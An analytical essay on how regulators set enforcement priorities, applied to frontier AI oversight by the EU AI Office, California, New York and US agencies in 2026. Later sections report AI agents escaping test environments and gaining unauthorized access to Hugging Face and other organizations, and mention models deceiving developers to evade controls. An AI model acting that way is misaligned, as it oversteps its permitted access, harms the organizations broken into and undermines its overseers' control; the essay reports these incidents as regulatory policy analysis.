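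Concentrating enforcement can also look like a failure at first, because offenders take time to notice that the risk has changed. Until they do, the agency has to punish more people than before. Kleiman warns that an agency that judges the strategy by early results may drop it just before it would have worked.

### Starting gently and escalating

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a different way to save effort in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines to closing the business only if the company doesn't cooperate at each step. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, describe this as "tit-for-tat", where inspectors cooperate with companies that cooperate and penalize companies that break the rules, often with increasing severity.

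Escalation lets an agency threaten every company with a penalty that it lacks the resources to impose on all of them. Suppose a breach saves a company $1.5 million, the fine is $10 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The expected fine is only $1 million, so the company breaks the rule. If a company caught in a breach must also undergo yearly audits for five years, which cost it $2 million each, being caught costs $20 million. The expected cost rises to $2 million, so the company complies. The agency has to staff audits only for the companies it catches.

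Some evidence suggests that this works for air pollution. The EPA puts repeat offenders in a special category with high fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimate in *Escalation of Scrutiny* that pollution damages would be 164 percent higher without this escalation. Their estimate comes from a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, so it depends on how well the model describes those decisions.

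The approach requires officials to judge who is cooperating, and Carrigan and Harrington warn that such discretion exposes an agency to pressure from interest groups. It also means that a company faces only a light penalty for its first breach. That is tolerable when a factory slightly exceeds its emission limit, since the regulator will get another chance. The regulator would have to start with much harsher penalties for a breach that could kill a million people.

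### What happened when regulators chose at random?

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

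The study counted workers' compensation claims instead of using companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often tell a company to keep better logs, so the logs could show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace had become safer.

The US Department of Labor's review rated the study's evidence as moderate, because the researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the names and had to find a matching comparison group themselves. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress, said that the method does not measure how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that inspectors don't visit. The results are therefore good evidence that an inspection helps the workplace inspected, but they don't test whether unpredictable inspections make other workplaces comply.

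The same researchers later studied a larger experiment at the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA program listed workplaces whose injury rates had been especially high two years earlier. Many local offices couldn't visit every workplace on their list, so software picked some at random.

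Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. They then simulated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

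| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Actual program: high injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest benefit from inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

A simple rule that anyone could apply with a spreadsheet achieves most of the gain. A single year's injury rate is partly luck, so a list based on one year includes workplaces that had a bad year and would have improved anyway. Conversable Economist suggests that agencies look for simple rules that capture most of the benefit, because companies and the public can understand them, and that they keep some randomness in which workplaces they inspect.

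Other analyses of the same program found smaller effects. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that injuries at inspected workplaces fell by 4 percent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. That result narrowly missed statistical significance. The published estimate is higher partly because it adjusts for workplaces in the comparison group that OSHA inspected later. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, found no statistically significant effect, though they cautioned that this doesn't prove the inspections were useless.

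Even the lower estimate would justify the inspections. The researchers valued preventing 2.4 serious injuries at about $125,000, so preventing 0.8 would be worth roughly $42,000, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

Johnson and colleagues also used the program to test whether the threat of an inspection makes workplaces safer. In an online appendix, they compared workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list with workplaces just below it. Those just above were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected. But among workplaces that OSHA had not selected for inspection, those just above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below. Companies also did not seem to be under-reporting injuries to stay off the list.

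This result is weaker evidence against the theory of random inspections than it looks, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The cutoff also changed from year to year, so managers would have found it hard to predict. The result fits Kleiman's point that people have to notice a threat before it can deter them. It also means the simulated gains might be different if OSHA published its new formula and companies responded to it.

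### Random visits against officials' judgment in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat compared random inspections with inspections that officials chose. The state's pollution regulator had strong powers, such as closing a plant or cutting off its utilities, but too few inspectors to make all the required visits. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

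In an experiment described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), adding random visits more than doubled the number of plant inspections but raised compliance only slightly. The random visits caught fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Left to themselves, officials visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model these choices, and estimated that an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

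This is strong evidence that experienced officials know something useful about where to inspect, but weaker evidence that the threat of random inspection fails to deter. If officials reserve costly penalties for the worst plants, a moderately dirty plant has little to fear from an extra visit. In the deterrence formula, doubling the chance of detection adds little deterrence when the penalty is close to zero.

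The officials chose whom to inspect better than a lottery would have, but their information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A few random visits, which can also reveal unreported harm, would show officials where their judgment is wrong.

### What carries over to five developers?

A regulator of frontier AI deals with a handful of companies, so it has little reason to choose which ones to inspect by lottery. With five developers, it can visit them all every year. It can't check everything at each one, though, so it could choose at random which duty to examine and when. If each developer has eight duties, there are 40 combinations, and a team that can check ten a year gives each a 25 percent chance of being checked. With a fine of $100 million, that chance is enough to deter a breach worth less than $25 million to the developer.

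Statistical targeting carries over less well to frontier AI. OSHA's researchers had records from thousands of workplaces, and nobody can train a reliable predictive model on five companies that keep changing what they make. The agency would have to rely on its engineers' knowledge, as Gujarat's officials relied on their own, and add an occasional random check.

Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how much the company gains from the breach. If releasing a model a month early is worth $300 million to a developer, and the largest possible fine is $500 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 60 percent before the developer will wait to finish its tests. Competition can raise the gain further. When four developers skip a test, the fifth loses more customers by running it, so breaches can encourage more breaches even though there are far too few companies to overwhelm an agency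 in the way Kleiman describes. A regulator that can delay or suspend a release can deter this kind of breach much better than one that can only issue fines.

Escalating from warnings to penalties suits a small industry in one respect, because the same people deal with each other for years and remember who cooperated. But the regulator depends on the companies for almost everything it knows, including their logs, access to their models and often their engineers' help in understanding both. A company that resents a fine can answer later questions slowly and literally. A regulator worried about losing that help may keep giving friendly warnings long after it should have imposed penalties.

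The agency could reduce this dependence by penalizing obstruction separately and more heavily than an ordinary breach, so that a company can't gain by being unhelpful. It could also have one team work with developers on research and another decide on penalties. The research team would then have less reason to oppose a fine, although companies might still treat the two teams as one.

Breaches by AI developers may also be hard to see. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a required safety document, but finding out whether it ran the tests described there takes skilled staff and access. The parking attendant's method would work well for missing documents. The agency could announce that it will act against the first developer to miss a deadline, and if every developer believes this, none will want to be first. The agency needs unpredictable checks to police the quality of the tests.

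### Should the first case be an easy one?

A new regulator chooses its first case before companies know what to expect, and there is a good argument for picking one it can win. Shimshack and Ward followed 217 large US paper mills from 1988 to 1996. In the year after a regulator fined one mill for polluting water, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, so most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation.

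The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging only $48,000. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had a much smaller effect than an additional fine. If a regulator oversees five companies that watch one another closely, a single penalty might have an even larger effect.

The argument against starting with easy cases is that companies also learn from what the regulator avoids. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax authority gives a lot of weight to whether wrongdoing will be easy to prove. The agency therefore audits many poor people who claim a tax credit, because its computers can spot their errors, even though audits of the very rich could bring in more money. An AI regulator that spent its first two years fining developers for late paperwork would also win many easy cases, but developers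 would conclude that they should file on time and need not worry about the other rules.

Companies learn more about how serious a regulator is from a case that a timid regulator would be unlikely to bring. Suppose companies think there is a 50 percent chance that the regulator is serious rather than timid. If a serious regulator would bring an easy case 90 percent of the time and a timid one 60 percent of the time, seeing an easy case should raise their estimate to 60 percent. If a serious regulator would bring a hard case 40 percent of the time and a timid one only 5 percent of the time, seeing a hard case should raise it from 50 to 89 percent.

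But the agency could lose a hard case, which would show developers that it lacks the evidence or the legal power to punish that kind of breach. Under the deterrence formula, an agency that brings hard cases but can't win them deters companies no more than one that avoids them. A long case would also tie up staff who could be making other checks. An agency with a few dozen staff probably shouldn't devote its first year to a breach it has only an even chance of proving.

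The paper mills suggest that a good first case might involve a real hazard and a violation that is easy to prove. Shimshack and Ward counted only fines for the pollution itself, not penalties for paperwork errors, so their results don't show that punishing late forms makes companies safer. The pollution violations were still easy to prove because each mill already had to report its own discharges every month, and staff who falsified a report could go to prison.

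For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a developer that released a model without a required safety test, or that withheld the results. A missing test is fairly easy to prove, and the agency needs the results before it can bring harder cases about the quality of the tests or the model itself.

The agency would have to bring one of those harder cases fairly soon. Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of a fine over the following year, and developers that saw no second case might reasonably decide that the first was an exception.

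## How have the bodies that oversee frontier AI set their priorities?

In December 2026 the EU's AI Office was close to choosing its first case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations of the two developers could open that month, over AI agents that had hacked four other organizations. The Office had some freedom to set its priorities, but legislators had already decided much of their order, both in Europe and in the two US states with laws on frontier AI.

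### The order written into the AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also test the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can add a model below that threshold, and a provider can argue that a model above it doesn't pose systemic risk.

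This threshold is a crude way to set priorities, but a new regulator can apply it without any data on harm. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training begins, so it can notify the AI Office before the model exists. But the threshold measures the size of the training run, not the danger of the model. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match a 2024 model that took 10^25 calculations with only 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026, and so stay below the threshold.

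The Act sets no threshold of deaths or losses for large-scale harm, but the 2025 code of practice names four risks that companies signing it must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, from July 2026, lists the same four and adds threats to fundamental rights.

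The code's list overlaps with the top of the Delphi panel's ranking, where weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities all scored highly. The code leaves out unemployment and the centralization of power, two of the five risks the panel thought would stay above 10 percent despite mitigation. Leaving them out is probably sensible for an agency whose main powers apply to developers, since a developer's safety team could do little about either.

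The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents set another order of priority. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model that copies itself out of the company's control), ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health or rights. It therefore has to report a breach to the AI Office sooner than a death, even though a death is more severe. This makes sense because a breach is more urgent. It can get worse by the day, while a faster report can't undo a death.

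Under the EU AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Press reports sometimes give 7 percent, which is the Act's maximum for banned practices. Christoph gives a maximum of 1 percent for companies that ignore a request for information, but Article 101 sets the same 3 percent limit for ignoring a request as for breaking the underlying rule. The higher limit matters for deterrence, because with a 1 percent limit a developer could reduce its maximum fine by two-thirds by withholding evidence of a violation.

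### Why discrimination has to wait

The order in which the rules start to apply is also a ranking of the hazards. The table combines the Commission's announcement with dates from Christoph and the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as manipulation that causes serious harm |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, without powers to enforce them |
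| August 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers, and duties to label chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
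| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Under the original Act, the rules for hiring software and similar systems would have applied from August 2026, the same day as the AI Office's new powers. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the rules by 16 months. Christoph explains that the Commission had tied the delay to when technical standards, and the arrangements for checking compliance with them, would be ready.

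The EU can now enforce duties about possible catastrophes, well before it can enforce most of the Act's duties about biased decisions. Frontier duties fall on a few companies that can work from a code of practice, while the high-risk rules cover thousands of products and need standards for each type. This order didn't require anyone to argue that bias was less serious. Discrimination laws still apply to an employer that uses biased software, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the software before using those laws. The postponed rules would have required the software's provider to look for bias in advance.

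Practical readiness therefore decided the order in the case of the delay. The effect resembles that of "cheap fixes first", but legislators were responding to the work of preparing the rules and did not estimate how much harm each rule would prevent.

### How California and New York define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and place the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

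New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended act follows California's definitions closely.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
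|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for large harm | No number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

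The states' definition of catastrophic risk is close to a "catastrophe first" rule, though its threshold is low compared with the million deaths used in the Delphi study. SB 53 also counts harm only if it results from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Sixty suicides linked to the same chatbot over a year would not qualify, because they are separate incidents and involve none of these behaviors, and gradual disempowerment could never qualify.

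California defines reportable incidents more narrowly still. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. A company may therefore have no duty to report that its model broke into another company's computers during a test if nobody was injured, although regulators need warnings of this kind.

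The penalties also look small beside what a developer could gain. If skipping a promised test brings a release forward and saves $50 million, a $1 million fine won't deter the company, even if it is certain to be caught, unless a court counts at least 50 separate violations. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, because journalists, customers and former staff can hold a company to the safety plan it has published.

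Outsiders began using SB 53 in this way almost immediately. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards the company's own plan called for. OpenAI said it had complied. California's attorney general, who enforces the act, does not appear to have made any penalty public by early December 2026. New York could not yet have brought a case.

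### Dialogue first, then letters

During the first year the duties were in force, the AI Office had no power to compel anyone to comply. It held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says the Office views these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and would continue or even intensify them after 2 August 2026. The Office could use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

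Those powers form a ladder similar to the one in *Responsive Regulation*. The Office can demand information, then demand access to a model so its own experts can evaluate it, then require the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Christoph points out that the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding access or measures, and that the Commission can make the company's promises in that dialogue legally binding. Binding promises could save a small agency years in court if they are specific enough to check.

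The Office's staff numbers partly explain its preference for dialogue. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds. The figures come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Christoph thought the unit was too small for its task and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

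The safety unit's forty people amount to eight for each of the five leading developers, but they can't all be inspectors. The unit has to follow new research and prepare evaluations as well as read what companies send in. The Office as a whole has also gained work from the AI Omnibus, which put it in charge of chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI on the largest online platforms. Complaints about unlabelled deepfakes on those platforms could take time from other tasks, though not necessarily from the safety unit's.

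The first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September, but that is hard to reconcile with an interview published on 26 August, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used the powers that week.

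That interview appeared in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which describes two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered three subjects:

- security, including how the company prevents people or AI systems from stealing its model
- outside evaluation, including how much access independent testers get and what the company does with their advice
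- monitoring of how people use the model after its release

The other set, which covered compliance with copyright rules, went to more than 30 companies. But according to a Reuters interview from 9 October, carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, the safety questions went to all of these companies, with copyright questions following later.

Virkkunen's speeches support Euractiv on this point. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, and that she described the same three subjects. She listed them again in Dublin on 14 October. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, which may explain the confusion. Virkkunen told Reuters that Chinese companies were among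 the recipients.

### How the Office picked its recipients

The Office used different rules to choose who received each set of questions. For safety, it started with the most capable models and then left out some of their developers, so a company could in effect lower its priority by cooperating. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Office had not written to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

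Christoph had expected something similar. In its guidelines, the Commission promised more trust to companies that signed the code of practice, and more numerous and detailed requests to those that did not, most prominently Meta. This gives companies a reason to sign, but a developer that is pleasant in meetings may get less scrutiny than its models warrant. The Office's dialogues are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

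For copyright, the Office wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. Anyone can see that a summary is missing, so this was close to the parking attendant's method of starting with obvious offenders. The work probably took little of the safety unit's time, because reading replies about copyright needs lawyers more than engineers who can test a model.

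Copyright would rank low on any list ordered by deaths or catastrophe. Pressure from publishers and musicians, who are organized and know they have a grievance, may partly explain why it came early, but the Commission has not said so. A simpler, legal explanation is that the Act requires a summary from every provider, the AI Office has to enforce that duty along with the others, and this one was easy to start on.

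There is better evidence for why security ranked near the top. Virkkunen warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can develop exploits for software flaws within minutes or hours. She said a major flaw can sell for over €1 million on the grey market, whereas an AI system needs only computing power to find one. If a model with that ability were stolen, the thief could also remove its safeguards. Protecting models from theft therefore reduces several risks at once, as built-in safeguards do.

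In its August requests, the Office asked companies what they were doing and did not yet judge whether it was good enough. This fits the argument for enforcing duties to produce information before enforcing limits on what a model may do. According to Euractiv, a company that fails to answer can expect a further request and then a fine, so the requests could also give the Office some cases that are easy to prove.

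### The incidents of summer 2026

By then, the public already knew of AI models gaining unauthorized access to outside systems, the hazard that came to dominate the Office's autumn. In July, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

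OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies in Dublin that day, and she listed the same subjects the August letters had covered, so it was unclear whether the incidents had prompted separate questions.

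On 25 November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed that the Office had sent requests to both companies about the incidents, and that the Scientific Panel had contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October. The panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement and can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk. According to the Commission, the special meeting dealt with loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves.

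The Office asked the companies about all instances in which their models had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The first question is the most valuable, because an agency that investigated only the break-ins that made the news would learn about a hazard only through its most visible cases. Asking about every instance is an easy way to find the others, provided the companies noticed them.

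The Commission's account does not mention Google, and the Commission has not said why. Google may have satisfied the Office through dialogue, or its disclosure may have come too late for the same round. If the Office questions only companies whose incidents are already notorious, developers will learn to say less about later incidents. The Office could avoid this by sending the same question to every provider of a systemic-risk model.

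Loss of control was on the code's list a year before any of these agents escaped, but publicity about the incidents seems to have made it a higher priority for the Office. In its July announcement, the Commission said that the rules also address risks that had "recently drawn public attention", and named European cybersecurity and AI acting outside human control. The panel also held a special meeting on loss of control, followed by questions to two named companies.

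That was a fair response, since agents from three developers had got into systems they were not supposed to enter. The panel is also looking beyond this subject, and at its meeting on 23 November it planned initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the decision to open formal proceedings might slip into January. Opening proceedings would not mean a fine soon afterwards. Christoph compares the Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of gaining its powers but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Frontier developers replace their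 models several times in two years.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The first cases could fail because of an exemption in the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption covers the summer incidents, because the agents were taking part in tests.

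Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle. Providers of systemic-risk models have a continuing duty to assess and reduce risks, which would mean little if it began only at release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model never released to the public may fall under the Act.

The exemption has an exception for testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, so the exception probably does not cover an accident in which an agent gets into another company's network. A court might read it more broadly, since the agent has reached the real world, but the Office would be unwise to rest its first case on that reading.

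The Office has a safer argument when the developer sells the tested model or a close relative of it. What the model did in testing is then evidence about the model on the market, so the provider should have considered it when assessing the risks. The Office seems to be relying on this argument when it asks about changes to risk assessments, since that question concerns what the companies did with their knowledge, not whether the tests themselves broke the law. The argument would be much weaker for a model that no customer ever uses.

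If the narrow reading prevails, the Office could be as powerless as US officials were before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It would have to wait until a model was released before dealing with a danger that had appeared months earlier. Legislators could remove the exemption for the most capable models, but they have just spent a year amending the Act and may not want to reopen it.

A case over a missing or misleading answer would avoid the problem, at least where the Office had the right to ask the question. The procedure is ready, because a regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

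### Washington's stronger tool

The US federal government has no law like the AI Act, yet it was the first to take a frontier model out of use. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

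Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. That description is fair, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably not treat the next request as voluntary.

The power to hold back a release is a stronger threat than a fine, but companies need to know what they must do to avoid it. The federal government published no rules explaining this, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. A developer can respond by asking permission for everything, which gives officials great influence over what it releases without showing the public which hazards they are trying to prevent.

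Using export controls also prioritises certain hazards, even if nobody writes the priority down, because the law behind the controls serves national security and foreign policy. Commerce can use that law against a model that might help a hostile state with cyberattacks, but it would be very hard to use against one that makes children lonely or rejects job applicants unfairly.

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted 200 days would cost $50 million, enough to cancel the gain from the skipped test in the earlier example.

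### Chatbots and children

The United States handles harm to children separately, through consumer-protection law. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, restrict children's use and make money from user engagement. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a company of breaking the law. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, accusing it of harming children through its chatbots.

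Consumer agencies took up this hazard much as the AI Office took up escaped agents. Parents had sued over the deaths of teenagers, and their lawsuits documented specific cases. The FTC is also asking about engagement, and the answers could provide evidence about dependence that short experiments have not. Acute harm thus led an agency to investigate chronic harm it might otherwise have left alone.

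*EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports Virkkunen's argument that the United States is arriving at the same protections as Europe through courts and state laws. This is plausible for children and chatbots but less so for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit requires a victim and the main federal tool against those risks has no published standard for a court to develop.

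### Which orders did they follow?

None of these bodies has published a ranking of hazards for its inspectors to follow. Their priorities have to be worked out from laws, letters and speeches, which are better evidence of what they did first than of why. The table compares their first moves with the schemes in the opening section. "Documented" means the reason appears in a law or an official's statement, and "inferred" means the reason fits the facts but no one responsible for the decision has confirmed it.

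| Body and first move | Nearest order | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| EU legislators: extra duties for systemic-risk models | Catastrophe first | Documented in the Act's focus on large-scale harm |
| EU legislators: postponed rules for high-risk systems | None; readiness decided | Documented: standards and compliance checks were not ready |
| AI Office: safety questions to the most advanced developers | Catastrophe first | Documented for security; the wish to gather evidence before setting limits is inferred |
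| AI Office: copyright questions to more than 30 companies | Quick, cheap fixes | Selection of non-responders documented; choice of an easy start inferred |
| AI Office: questions about escaped agents | Most visible first, for a hazard already on the catastrophe list | Link to the incidents documented; influence of publicity inferred |
| California and New York: laws on catastrophic risk | Catastrophe first, from about 50 casualties | Documented in the definitions |
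| US Commerce Department: withdrawal of Anthropic's models | No published order | Concern about catastrophic misuse inferred |
| FTC and Kentucky: action on chatbots and children | Most visible first, with some attention to chronic harm | Protection of children documented; influence of the parents' lawsuits inferred |

Three of the six schemes do not appear in the table. No body began with the hazards that have the highest ratio of chronic to acute harm, and none chose a hazard because it offered the widest range of controls. None started with the least visible harms either, although the AI Office's question about every breach of containment is a small step in that direction.
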